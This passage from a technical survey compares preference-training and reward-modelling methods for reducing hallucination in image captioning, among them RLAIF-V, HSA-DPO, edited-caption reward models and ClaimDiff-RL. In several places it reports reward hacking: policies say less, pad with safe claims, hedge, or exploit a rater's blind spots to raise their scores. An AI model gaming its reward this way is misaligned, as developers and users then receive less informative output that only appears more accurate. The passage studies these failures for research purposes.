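Like M-HalDetect's labels, the count ignores coverage, so "A woman sits at a café table" scores 0 and ranks above both descriptions. A rater's mistakes strengthen this preference for saying little. If it wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a perfectly accurate description with 20 claims loses one point on average, and one with four claims loses 0.2. Yu and colleagues drop pairs in which the preferred response is too short, until the average difference in length is less than one word. This prevents the policy from learning simply to write less, but the policy can still learn to fill the same space with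 safe statements.

Asking a separate question for every claim takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues reduced this by having a language model compare each response with one detailed AI-written caption. But if the caption omits the doorway, the model cannot use it to check whether the waiter is real. *ClaimDiff-RL* makes claim checking part of reinforcement learning itself.

### Fewer errors, and which steps mattered

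Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with DPO in four rounds, collecting new responses for each round and using LLaVA-NeXT, a larger open model, as the rater. The response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. People also checked answers to RLHF-V's 146 test prompts for every kind of error, and the rate they found fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. The rate fell by 81% on the object test but by 34% on the human one, so the model still made many errors that an object list does not cover.

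In a second experiment, OmniLMM, an open model with 12 billion parameters, rated its own claims. Its human-measured hallucination rate fell from 52.7% to 35.6%, below GPT-4V's 45.9%. A model can evidently detect some of its own false claims when it rates them one at a time.

Accuracy improved without a loss of helpfulness, at least on the researchers' own benchmark. There, GPT-4 compared answers with GPT-4V's, using long image descriptions that people had checked. OmniLMM's win rate rose from 44.7% to 58.1% on trustworthiness and from 18.5% to 28.3% overall, still far behind GPT-4V. When asked about the main colors in a before-and-after picture of a renovated room, the trained model mentioned neutral tones and "pops of color" but not that there were two pictures. Yu and colleagues used only the yes/no part of AMBER, so they didn't measure coverage directly.

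Their most informative comparison for the question of ambiguity kept the rater and changed what it judged. In one version, LLaVA-NeXT gave each whole response an overall score based on points for accuracy and helpfulness. In the other, it judged claims. The table also includes a smaller rater and an equal amount of data from VLFeedback:

| Labels | Agreement with people | Hallucination, Object HalBench |
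|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 54.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, overall score | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| OmniLMM, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| VLFeedback (GPT-4V, overall ratings) | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Training on the overall scores hardly changed the model, while training on the claim judgments cut its hallucination rate by more than half. This is good evidence that a rater too weak to judge a whole response can still judge its parts. The result does not show that ambiguity caused the overall scores to fail. LLaVA-NeXT may have been poor at following a long scoring guide, and the overall score included helpfulness, which the claim count leaves out.

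The agreement figures are less precise than they look. Yu and colleagues count a label as correct if people consider the preferred response at least as good as the other, so ties count in the rater's favor. If people saw a third of the pairs as ties, a rater choosing at random would reach 66.7%, the same as the overall scores. Yu and colleagues do not report the number of pairs, but several of the percentages would fit a sample of only 30. With so few pairs, the gap between 66.7% and 96.7% would still be meaningful, but the gap between 92.3% and 96.7% would not.

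How the answers are added up also matters. When Yu and colleagues scored responses by the share of rejected claims instead of the number, agreement with people fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, and the trained model's human-measured hallucination rate was 53.4% instead of 41.8%. A share can favor the response with more errors, because two false claims in ten score better than one in four. A model can also offset an invented object by adding a few obviously true claims.

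To test whether similar style matters, Yu and colleagues replaced the preferred responses in one set of pairs with human-corrected text from RLHF-V. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 10.1% to 25.7%, even though people had checked the new text. They suspect that the new text introduced shallow patterns, which the model learned instead of accuracy. But the text was also off-policy, since none of the responses in RLHF-V's released data came from this version of LLaVA, and Yang and colleagues argue that DPO learns little from such text. Because the experiment changed the style and made the text off-policy at the same time, it cannot separate the two effects.

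Later studies have used RLAIF-V's pairs as a training baseline.

### HSA-DPO: weighting errors by severity

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) score hallucinations by severity, which a simple count ignores. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4V label the sentences in a small set of responses, then used the labels to train an open model to find errors. This model gives each sentence 0 points if it is accurate, 1 if it gets a minor detail wrong, 2 if the error is noticeable but leaves the scene understandable, and 3 if the error fundamentally changes the scene. Another model then rewrites the response without the errors, which produces pairs similar to RLHF-V's. The researchers put the cost of 16,000 pairs at $600, compared with $4,800 for human annotation.

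The severity *S* of a response is its average over all sentences. If description A had five sentences, with 1 point for the clock and 3 for the waiter, *S* would be 4/5 = 0.8. Hallucination severity-aware DPO (HSA-DPO) multiplies the rejected response's term in the loss by this number:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - S \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid I,x)}\right]\right)$$

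When *S* is 1, this is ordinary DPO. Higher values penalize the rejected response more, and lower values less. Because *S* is an average, adding five accurate sentences would halve it to 0.4, even though the waiter would be just as misleading.

The weight also affects the correct text. In ordinary DPO, the contributions of wording shared by both versions largely cancel. With *S* at 0.8, only about four fifths of this contribution cancels, so training makes the shared wording slightly more likely. This helps if the wording is accurate, but it reinforces any error the detector missed. The rescaling factor *Z* also no longer cancels, so the loss does not follow exactly from DPO's derivation.

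Xiao and colleagues tested each part of the method on LLaVA-1.5:

| Training | Hallucination, Object HalBench | Hallucination, AMBER | Coverage, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Rewriting without error detection | 42.1% | 32.4% | 52.1% |
| Whole-response feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0% | 27.3% | 53.6% |
| Detected errors, ordinary DPO | 6.7% | 15.5% | 47.8% |
| Detected errors, HSA-DPO | 5.3% | 13.4% | 47.3% |

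Most of the improvement comes from finding errors sentence by sentence, and weighting them by severity adds little. With the weighting, GPT-4V's severity rating for the remaining hallucinations fell by 8%, from 0.65 to 0.60, while the hallucination rate on AMBER fell by 14%, so there is no sign that the method removed the worst errors first. The two methods with the fewest hallucinations also had the lowest coverage.

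Severity labels also bring back some of the original disagreement, because readers with different needs would disagree about how serious the invented waiter is.

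## Pairs that differ in one fact: a reward model trained without rankings

Changing the woman's coat from green to blue in description A of the café replaces one true claim with a false one, so a developer can label the pair without asking anyone. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on pairs of this kind in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. Their program introduces errors into captions that the researchers assume are accurate, whereas RLHF-V's annotators corrected flawed responses.

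### From an edited caption to a score

The captions come from PixMo, a public dataset of detailed image descriptions. To make each pair, a program replaces words for color, number, size or position in a caption, so both versions have the same author and length. In the researchers' example, a caption describes two brown horses next to a red fence, and the program changes "red" to "blue". Making 22,000 pairs takes ten seconds on one processor core.

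Many of the pairs are less simple than the horses example. In the set of 15,000 used for most of the tests, about half have one such substitution and 15% have every such word replaced. In the rest, the program added the end of another caption (17% of the set), reordered the sentences and dropped some (10%), or used the caption of a different image (8%).

The scorer sits on top of Qwen3-VL, an open multimodal model whose own parameters stay fixed. When the model reads an image, a prompt and a caption, one of its intermediate layers produces a list of numbers for each token. Averaging these lists over the caption gives a vector *h*, and the score is a weighted sum of its entries:

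$$r(I,x,y) = \theta \cdot h(I,x,y)$$

Training changes only the weights θ, 2,048 of them for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The Bradley-Terry loss compares each original caption with its own edited copy and with the edited copies of seven other captions. The researchers used human labels only to choose the layer, which they selected by its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench (Yasunaga et al.).

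### The scorer learns every difference

For an idealized version of this training, Li and colleagues prove that the best possible score is

$$r^*(I,x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y \mid I,x)}{q(y \mid I,x)} + C$$

Here *p* is the probability of the response on the preferred side of the data, *q* is its probability on the rejected side, and β and *C* are constants. The formula has no term for truth, so any feature more common on the preferred side raises the score, whether it is a correct color, a turn of phrase or a certain length.

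Suppose people wrote all the preferred captions and a model wrote all the rejected ones. False claims occur in 20% of the human captions and 40% of the model's, and a particular phrase occurs in 20% of the human captions and 2% of the model's. If the two features are independent and β is 1, being free of false claims adds 0.98 points to a caption's score and containing the phrase adds 2.51. The scorer would therefore rate a false caption with the phrase above a true one without it.

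Li and colleagues tried almost exactly this, using PixMo captions as the preferred responses and the policy's captions of the same images as the rejected ones. The resulting scorer ranked 36% of Multimodal RewardBench's pairs correctly, well below chance. When it chose among 16 captions by the same model, it picked one with a hallucinated object more often than a random choice would have. It had learned to tell a human author from a model, which doesn't help and can hurt when a model wrote both responses. This failure can occur without noisy labels, since the human captions may well have been better in every pair.

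Using a different image's caption as the rejected response also fails, because a reward model can succeed on such pairs just by checking whether the caption is on topic. That check can't separate the two café descriptions, which are both on topic. A model trained only on these pairs got 99% of them right but did slightly worse on Multimodal RewardBench than the untrained model.

Editing a single caption removes most of these differences, but it does not teach the scorer to ignore them. If both captions in a pair always have the same length, the pairs don't show how length should affect the score, and the scorer still ends up giving it some weight. Shorter captions tended to score higher with the 2-billion-parameter model (a correlation of −0.57 between score and length), while longer ones did with the 8-billion-parameter model (+0.44), although the program made the edits in the same way for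 both. On a category of Multimodal RewardBench where length alone identifies the correct answer, accuracy was 99.8% for the smaller model's scorer and 18.7% for the larger one's.

A reward model can also learn to spot planted errors from the text alone. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained a reward model on POVID, a dataset whose rejected answers are good answers with hallucinations injected. The model ranked 100% of held-out POVID pairs correctly but only 47.8% of the pairs in one of the other datasets. A version that never received the images still ranked 99.5% of POVID pairs correctly. The injected errors often came with irrelevant descriptive detail, which was enough to identify the bad answer.

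Human corrections also contain textual cues to which response is preferred. On RLHF-V's pairs, Li, Wen and colleagues got 87.0% accuracy with the images and 85.5% without them. The corrected response was longer in 67.8% of the training pairs, but evening out the lengths in the test data lowered the image-free accuracy only slightly. A reward model can therefore learn to recognize corrected text without learning to check it against the image.

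One safeguard is to plant errors in both directions. *EAVer* (2026), which trains a fact-checking model for text, uses 405 pairs that correct a wrong verdict of "supported" and 389 that correct a wrong "unsupported", so a model that always favors one verdict gets about half the pairs wrong. For the caption edits, Li and colleagues compared originals with edited copies that were still true. The smaller scorer rated the original higher 51% of the time, so it does not simply penalize edited text. The larger one rated the original higher only 29% of the time, which is hard to explain if its scores depend only on facts.

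### Edits against RLAIF-V's pairs

The two responses in an RLAIF-V pair come from the same model and match in style, but they can differ in many claims at once. Li and colleagues trained on 15,000 pairs of each kind, using the smallest Qwen3-VL. The Multimodal RewardBench column covers only the five categories that the researchers considered informative:

| Training pairs | What was trained | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
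|---|---|---|---|
| One word changed | scorer only | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Mixed edits | scorer only | 58.4% | 67.9% |
| RLAIF-V | scorer only | 54.4% | 66.0% |
| RLAIF-V | whole model | 61.3% | 73.5% |

When the model is frozen, the edits have an advantage of two to five points, though the researchers put it at three to five in their abstract. Training the whole model on RLAIF-V's pairs more than closes the gap, raising accuracy across all of Multimodal RewardBench's categories from 57.7% to 68.6%. RLAIF-V's pairs evidently contained information that a weighted sum of fixed features could not extract. The frozen scorer ranked only 55% of held-out RLAIF-V pairs correctly, compared with 82% of held-out one-word edits.

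Two details complicate the comparison. The edited captions are more than twice as long as RLAIF-V's responses, so the same number of pairs contains more text. Also, about a quarter of VL-RewardBench's pairs overlap with RLAIF-V's data. On the remaining pairs, the fully trained RLAIF-V model scored 72.7% and the model trained on one-word edits scored 74.7%.

Li and colleagues also tried changing three words per caption, and then every editable word, 13.6 on average. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs was 78.1% with one change and 79.7% with either three or all. Isolating a single error therefore did not help this scorer, as long as the two captions differed in little besides facts. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly found that, with text, fully edited answers worked about as well as answers with one edit. Both results are evidence against the idea that corrections work mainly by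 showing exactly which words were wrong.

The experiment did not include human rankings, and RLAIF-V's rule-based labels contain none of the disagreement found in such rankings. Training the same frozen scorer on comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF or MM-RLHF would test more directly how much harm ambiguous labels do.

### VL-RewardBench and two scorers that tie

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 difficult pairs for testing AI raters. Of these, 749 concern hallucination and come from POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V. For these and the general questions, the researchers kept only pairs that four small models all misjudged. People then removed pairs with wrong labels, responses that differed only in style, or two incorrect responses. This cut 3,785 candidates to 932. The other 318 pairs are about reasoning.

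The selection made the benchmark hard. GPT-4o ranked 65.8% of the pairs correctly, whereas Gemini models exceeded 95% on pairs drawn at random from the same sources. Scores have since improved, and *Rationale Matters* (2026) reports 75.2% overall and 93.1% on hallucination.

The same selection also removes most of the ambiguity. It would probably have excluded the café pair, since both descriptions misread the clock. A high score therefore shows that a reward model can identify the correct response when there is one, but not how it ranks two flawed ones. The hallucination pairs also include planted errors from POVID, which may favor a scorer trained on planted errors. The scorer built on the largest Qwen3-VL reached 72.4%, ahead of GPT-4o.

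Li, Wei and colleagues offer evidence that accuracy on the benchmark predicts usefulness. Six AI raters each chose the best of eight answers to MMMU-Pro exam questions, and the gain from their choices correlated with their benchmark accuracy at 0.95 for one answering model and 0.91 for another. However, six raters is a small sample. A rater that can solve an exam question itself will also naturally choose well, so the result may not extend to choosing the most truthful description of a photograph.

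Li, Fan and colleagues found that scorers with similar benchmark scores can have different abilities. They sorted their edits with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. They trained one scorer on the quarter of edits that lowered CLIP's score most and another on the quarter that lowered it least. The two performed about equally on Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench's 749 hallucination pairs, the first was right 72.0% of the time and the second 78.4%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. On the reasoning pairs, the first did better, at 63.4% to the second's 56.8%.

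The cause of the difference is unclear. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a text, and the captions average 150 words. In 43% of pairs the edit fell beyond that limit, and the "invisible" quarter consists of such pairs. The two scorers may therefore differ because one was trained on errors near the start of captions and the other on errors further on. Whatever the cause, the gap appears in VL-RewardBench's category scores, so a developer who reads those instead of a single average would have some warning.

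### CHAIR: choosing among a model's own captions

Li and colleagues tested whether the scorers were useful in practice by having Qwen3-VL write 16 captions per image, letting each scorer pick one, and measuring hallucination with CHAIR. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced this measure for the 80 kinds of object labeled in COCO. A program finds the object words in a caption, maps synonyms such as "player" to "person", and checks them against COCO's labels and human-written captions. CHAIR reports the share of captions that contain a hallucinated object and the share of object mentions that are hallucinated.

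Neither café description contains an error by this measure. The picture has a clock, and the time it shows doesn't matter. The invented waiter counts at most as a person, and there is a person in the picture. CHAIR also ignores omissions, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports it with recall, a measure of coverage.

The table gives response-level rates, averaged over two sizes of Qwen3-VL and two sets of 500 prompts:

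| How the caption was chosen | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| At random from the 16 | 39.1% |
| No choice: the model's most likely caption | 37.1% |
| Scorer trained on human against model captions | 42.3% |
| Scorer trained on edits (8-billion-parameter model) | 39.7% |
| Scorer retrained on the model's own checked errors | 32.1% |
| Best possible choice | 7.7% |

The scorer trained on edits did no better than chance. Yet when the researchers planted one error in a copy of one of these captions, every scorer ranked the original above the copy at least 93% of the time. But the error lowered the score by only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores within a set of 16. Real captions of one image also differ in length, wording and choice of detail, and the scorer had not learned from its training pairs how to weigh those differences.

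The scorer that did help was trained on a different kind of pair, a success and a failure from the model's own outputs. Li and colleagues identified these by checking captions with CHAIR and exam answers against a key. After training on 3,462 such pairs, the scorer chose captions with a hallucination rate 5.1 points below that of the model's most likely captions (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). On prompts left out of its training, the reduction was 4.1 points. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, compared with 67.9% for the scorer trained on edits.

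These pairs break the single-fact rule, since two sampled captions differ in many ways. But the same model wrote both captions and the label does not depend on taste, and these properties seem to matter more. The pairs also contain mistakes the model actually makes. The gain is narrower than "fewer hallucinations" suggests, because CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the final measurement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows the captions mention fewer COCO objects that are absent from the image, not that they became more factual in general or stayed as informative.

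The 5.1-point cut also does not come from training the policy. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen3-VL with DPO on its own responses, the response-level rate fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with checked labels and to 41.2% with randomly ordered pairs. Labels from a scorer trained on edits lowered it to 39.0%, but also made captions 7% shorter. The checked labels lowered the mention-level rate the most, from 8.3% to 7.3%. Overall, the labels improved little on the random pairs.

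Studies of text models also find that benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to use:

- *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) examined reward models that each chose one of 32 answers per question. In 30 of 70 combinations of reward model and test, the choices were worse than always taking the answer with the same sample number. That is a demanding baseline, because the researchers picked the best number in hindsight.
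- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared reward models' positions on two other benchmarks of personal preferences with their results in best-of-*n* selection and PPO. The rank correlations were all below 0.15.
- Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used reward models to select training data across prompts. The one that ranked responses to the same prompt most accurately selected a lower-rated set than one trained to match each prompt's average rating.

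The last result occurs because a benchmark that compares only responses to the same prompt cannot detect when all the scores for that prompt are too high or too low.

A reward model that does well on benchmarks can still be useful. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes one with the best average among open models on six multimodal benchmarks, and training a policy against it with GRPO substantially improved open-ended answers. But one success does not show that the top-ranked model will be more useful than the fifth-ranked one.

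### EmoGavel: finding and repairing planted errors

A program that plants an error in a text can also record the error's location and the original wording. The caption scorer uses only the order of the two captions. *EmoGavel* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the location and original wording to train an AI rater for descriptions of people's emotions in video clips.

The pairs come from a dataset that several of the researchers introduced in *Learning to Prefer Reliably* (2026). A language model proposes one local change to a description that people preferred, and a program applies it without altering the rest. The change can replace the emotion, misstate its intensity, contradict something in the clip, or remove a piece of evidence. Automatic checks and a second pass by the language model then reject faulty edits. The researchers avoid free rewriting because it could alter style, length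 or other facts.

EmoGavel's rater has to choose the better description, quote the wrong phrase in the other one and restore the original. If someone in a clip is "disappointed" and the edited description calls them "confident", the rater should quote "confident" and supply "disappointed". During reinforcement learning, a wrong choice earns nothing, even if the repair is good. A right choice earns 1 point, plus up to 0.25 for locating the error and 0.25 for repairing it.

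The table shows scores out of 100. The first two columns use weighted F1, a measure similar to accuracy, and natural pairs are ones in which people compared two separately written descriptions:

| Training of the rater | Natural pairs | Planted errors | Locating and repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences on natural pairs | 77.1 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Adding preferences on planted errors | 77.2 | 77.1 | 45.1 |
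| Adding locations and repairs | 78.1 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Adding reinforcement learning (EmoGavel) | 79.8 | 88.2 | 77.3 |

Learning to choose correctly between two descriptions that differ in one phrase did not teach the rater to name the phrase. Part of the increase from 45.1 to 72.8 must come from practice, since the earlier versions had never trained on naming the phrase. Even so, a label seems to leave much of the credit assignment undone, even when the pair differs in only one phrase.

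The gains on planted errors also carried over only weakly to natural pairs. Adding planted pairs raised the score on planted errors by seven points and the score on natural pairs by 0.1. The full method gained 18 points on planted errors and less than three on natural pairs. Natural pairs may be harder to improve on because the rejected description is sometimes less popular rather than wrong. But *World Models in Words* (2026) found a gap with real errors too. A multimodal model trained on planted mistakes about physical processes correctly ranked 79% of pairs with new kinds of planted mistakes, and 71% of pairs with mistakes a model had made itself, which could involve several steps at once.

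Huang and colleagues name naturally occurring errors as the next problem to work on. Emotions add a difficulty that objects such as fences and horses do not. The "repair" restores whatever was in the preferred description, so if its writer misread the person's face, the rater is rewarded for repeating the mistake.

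## ClaimDiff-RL: one overall score against a list of errors

A developer who trains a captioning model with an AI rater can ask the rater for one overall score per caption, or have it list the caption's errors and use a program to calculate the score from the list. *ClaimDiff-RL*, released in May 2026, compares these two approaches using the same starting model, images, rater and training algorithm.

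### Four ways to score the same captions

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-32B on two million long captions written by Gemini 3 Pro. They then used GRPO to train four copies of the fine-tuned model on 10,000 of the images. The policy wrote eight captions per image, and Gemini 3 Pro rated each one.

Two of the copies learned from an overall score between 0 and 10, which Gemini gave each caption. For one copy, Gemini had only the image and the caption. For the other, it also had a reference caption it had written earlier. Its instructions were to consider both accuracy and coverage, not to reward length, and to "penalize hallucination more than omission", but they did not specify how much more.

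For the other two copies, Gemini listed the differences between the caption and the reference. It checked each difference against the image and recorded any errors in the caption or the reference. Errors had a severity of 3 for a false claim, 2 for a missing or incomplete detail and 1 for a problem of style.

The researchers also guarded against two shortcuts. A caption that produced no differences got a neutral reward, so the policy could not get the full reward by being vague. Since AI raters tend to reward hedging, the program allowed one hedge per 90 words and cut the reward by about 10% for each additional one. This reduced hedging from 1.75 to 0.89 hedges per 100 words.

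### From a list of errors to a reward

Let *D* be the number of differences, *E*<sub>cap</sub> and *E*<sub>ref</sub> the weighted error totals for the caption and the reference, and *W* the largest weight. The relative reward compares the two totals, and the actor-only reward uses only the caption's:

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E_{\text{cap}} - E_{\text{ref}}}{2WD}, \qquad R_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{cap}}}{WD}$$

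The default weights are 1 for style errors, 1.25 for omissions and 1.6 for false claims. Suppose café description A is the caption and description B is the reference:

| Difference | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | none | omitted (1.25) |
| Two cups | none | omitted (1.25) |
| Chalkboard menu | none | omitted (1.25) |
| Wet pavement | none | omitted (1.25) |
| Time on the clock | false (1.6) | false (1.6) |
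| Waiter | false (1.6) | none |
| **Total** | 3.2 | 6.6 |

With six differences, *WD* is 9.6. The relative reward is 0.5 + 3.4/19.2 = 0.68, and the actor-only reward is 1 − 3.2/9.6 = 0.67.

Although the results are similar here, the two rewards create different incentives. Each is an average over the differences, and a single difference contributes the following:

| What the rater finds | Relative | Actor-only |
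|---|---|---|
| Both captions are right | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The caption adds a true detail that the reference omits | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| The caption omits a detail that the reference includes | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Both make a false claim | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only the caption makes a false claim | 0 | 0 |

Under the relative reward, a true detail missing from the reference receives more reward than a claim both captions get right, which encourages the policy to go beyond the reference. The penalty for a false claim is also smaller if the reference contains one too. The actor-only reward makes neither adjustment.

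With these weights, a false claim is penalized 1.28 times as much as an omission. Description A does better than B at any weight below 4. If they swap roles and B becomes the caption, its rewards are only 0.32 and 0.31.

### Fewer hallucinations, shorter captions

To measure the effects, the researchers had Gemini compare new captions of 160 images with human-written ones and check the differences against the images. Training on a single score reduced hallucinations quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more of the important facts, especially when the rater had no reference. The relative reward produced the longest captions and kept omissions low. The actor-only reward steadily reduced hallucinations and increased omissions only slightly.

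The table shows results on CAPability, a public captioning benchmark. CAPability's F1 scores fall when a caption gets details wrong or leaves them out. The last column is average accuracy on five visual question-answering tests.

| Training | CAPability average | Object counts | Spatial relations | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.5 | 44.1 | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| Single score, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 | 55.6 | 60.1 |
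| Single score with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 | 57.2 | 61.3 |
| Actor-only reward | 69.3 | 45.6 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| Relative reward | 71.5 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 63.5 |

Only the relative reward clearly improved captioning. The actor-only reward left the average almost unchanged, and on image questions it did slightly worse than the single score with a reference.

The captions are probably shorter partly because omissions are harder to notice than false claims. A false claim is in the text, but to find an omission the rater has to think of something the caption could have said. When Gemini evaluated the relative-reward model's captions without the human-written reference, it found 0.44 omissions per caption instead of 0.80, and 0.97 hallucinations instead of 1.52. If a rater misses nearly half the omissions, the policy can delete a doubtful claim with little penalty.

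This can't be the whole explanation, because captions also shrank when the single-score rater had a reference. The instruction to penalize hallucinations more may also have contributed. Gemini may have treated a false claim as several times worse than an omission, while the list-based rewards fixed the ratio at 1.28. The experiment therefore changed both the weight on errors and the form of the score. A fairer test would give the single-score rater the same explicit weights.

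### What carries over to human rankings

A single score can make captions shorter or longer, depending on which model gives it. In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on single scores from two different raters. When the reward model UnifiedReward gave the scores, captions shrank until the policy wrote only ":description". The researchers attribute this to the short captions in UnifiedReward's training data. When Qwen2.5-VL rated its own captions, they became long and only loosely connected to the image.

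ClaimDiff-RL tested the captions by having a text-only model answer questions about the images from the captions alone. Average accuracy was 39.9% before training, 38.4% with UnifiedReward and 42.5% with self-rating. It reached 48.3% with a reward based on answering such questions, although that reward closely resembles the test.

Human rankings can also push a model toward longer or shorter answers. In LLaVA-RLHF, the reward model trained on crowdworkers' rankings led to longer answers, so the shrinking captions in *ClaimDiff-RL* don't show how human rankings would affect length. But a ranking loses the same information as an overall score, since neither records whether a caption did badly because of false claims or omissions. The policy can then improve its reward by reducing whichever is easier to reduce.

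The experiment also involved no disagreement between annotators, since one model following one set of instructions produced all the scores. Captions still deteriorated, so getting annotators to agree would not be enough to prevent this problem. Training on human rankings adds another source of error, the reward model, whereas Gemini scored the policy's captions directly.

### A list of errors still needs a weight

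The researchers varied the severity weights for the relative reward, with the hedging penalty switched off:

| Weights (style, omission, false claim) | Hallucinations per caption | Omissions per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Listing errors did not remove the trade-off between hallucination and coverage. As the weights rose, the model made about two fewer hallucinations for each extra omission. The last row is therefore best for a developer who considers the two equally bad, while the first is best only for one who considers an omission more than twice as bad as a hallucination. The researchers chose the middle row, where the model came closest to Gemini's own captions. It made an average of 0.52 more errors per caption than Gemini there, compared with 0.92 and 0.86 more in the other rows.

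The table shows the choice but not exactly what each weight does. Between the last two rows, the penalty for a false claim relative to an omission rises only from 1.28 to 1.33, yet hallucinations fall by 18%. The lower relative penalty for style errors may contribute, as may chance differences between training runs.

In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also state the weight explicitly. Their reward is α times completeness plus (1 − α) times correctness. Completeness is the share of questions about the image that a rater can answer from the caption, and correctness is the average degree to which the image supports the caption's claims. They adopted two rewards because training on completeness alone eventually made captions less accurate, even as the reward kept rising.

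Even with an explicit weight, the ranking depends on how errors are measured. The two café descriptions have the same share of true claims, so this formula would score A higher at any α above zero, while RLAIF-V's count of errors would rank B higher.

Captions can also get shorter when a model checks them claim by claim. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) combined three rewards: the share of a caption's claims that are true and refer to something visible, the share of a reference caption's facts that it covers, and a score for clear and fluent writing. After training without a length limit, the average caption length fell from 131 words to 81, and DCScore, a combined measure of accuracy and coverage, fell from 43.3 to 39.0.

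The researchers suspect that the model avoided hallucinations by saying less. But the fluency reward evidently played a part, because when they removed it, captions grew to 375 words and DCScore rose to 53.4, although this also removed the length limit. To fix this, they kept the fluency reward but gave it only when a caption was between half and twice the length of the reference. Captions then averaged 203 words, with a DCScore of 52.0.

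The result also depended on how the researchers combined the rewards. The successful version divided each reward by its spread among an image's captions before adding the rewards together. When they added the raw rewards first, captions averaged 96 words and DCScore fell to 38.0. Dividing by the spread increases the influence of rewards that vary little between captions, so it changes the effective weights even when the stated weights are equal.

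### How reliable is the list?

Three experts checked about 300 of the hallucinations and omissions Gemini reported for *ClaimDiff-RL*'s test and judged 87% of these labels correct. This is accurate enough for comparing averages over many captions. But the experts checked only errors Gemini reported, so the 87% doesn't measure how many errors Gemini missed.

That gap matters because Gemini also wrote the training captions and references, supplied the rewards and measured the results. A policy trained on Gemini's ratings could learn to make mistakes that Gemini misses, and Gemini's evaluation would then count them as improvements. The CAPability and image-question results are useful outside checks, and they support the relative reward more than the actor-only one.

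The researchers also had GPT-5.2 count the errors in 480 captions: 160 each from the fine-tuned model and the two models trained on lists of errors. The table gives the rank correlation between the two raters' counts for individual captions, where 1 would mean they ordered the captions identically and 0 that their orders were unrelated:

| Captions | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| All, with human reference | 0.537 | 0.334 |
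| All, without reference | 0.377 | 0.284 |
| Fine-tuned model, with reference | 0.651 | 0.372 |
| Relative reward, with reference | 0.452 | 0.270 |
| Actor-only reward, with reference | 0.459 | 0.288 |

Agreement on omissions is weak. Two raters can correctly confirm that a caption contains a false claim and still disagree about which missing facts are important enough to count. Human annotators make a similar judgment when they weigh coverage in a ranking, so some of the ambiguity remains in the list of errors.

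The raters also agreed less about the two trained models, which the researchers attribute to subtler remaining errors. The lower agreement could also mean that those models had learned to exploit Gemini's blind spots, and we cannot tell from the correlations alone which explanation is right.

GPT-5.2 did not rate the models trained on single scores, so the evidence that their omissions rose comes from Gemini's counts. Their shorter captions and lower CAPability scores also suggest a rise.

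### VCap: itemized errors, then three scores

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, published a similar method in the same month. Their rater also compares a caption with a reference, checks the differences against the image and lists the problems it confirms. But the rater itself then turns the list into scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and writing quality. The reward is

$$R = 0.05\,s_{\text{corr}} + 0.04\,s_{\text{comp}} + 0.01\,s_{\text{text}}$$

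VCap is a compromise between a single score and a calculated one, because the weights between its three scores are explicit but the rater still decides how many points to deduct for an invented waiter.

Lu and colleagues argue that even a poor reference can train a better captioner. They imagine an image with *N* facts, of which the reference includes *m* at random. If a caption has *c* correct facts and *e* errors, the probability that it covers the whole reference and the probability that none of its errors concerns a fact in the reference are

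$$P_{\text{cover}} = \binom{c}{m}\bigg/\binom{N}{m}, \qquad P_{\text{clean}} = \binom{N-m}{e}\bigg/\binom{N}{e}$$

If there are 20 facts and the reference includes five of them, a caption with 15 correct facts and two errors has probabilities of 0.19 and 0.55. Both probabilities are highest when the caption includes every fact and has no errors, regardless of how many facts the reference includes.

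Lu and colleagues conclude from this that the reward has no built-in trade-off between completeness and correctness. But a policy cannot choose *c* and *e* separately. When it is uncertain about the time on a clock, stating a time may add either a correct fact or an error. References are also not random samples. If the model that writes them never reads clocks, comparing captions with them will rarely reveal a wrong time.

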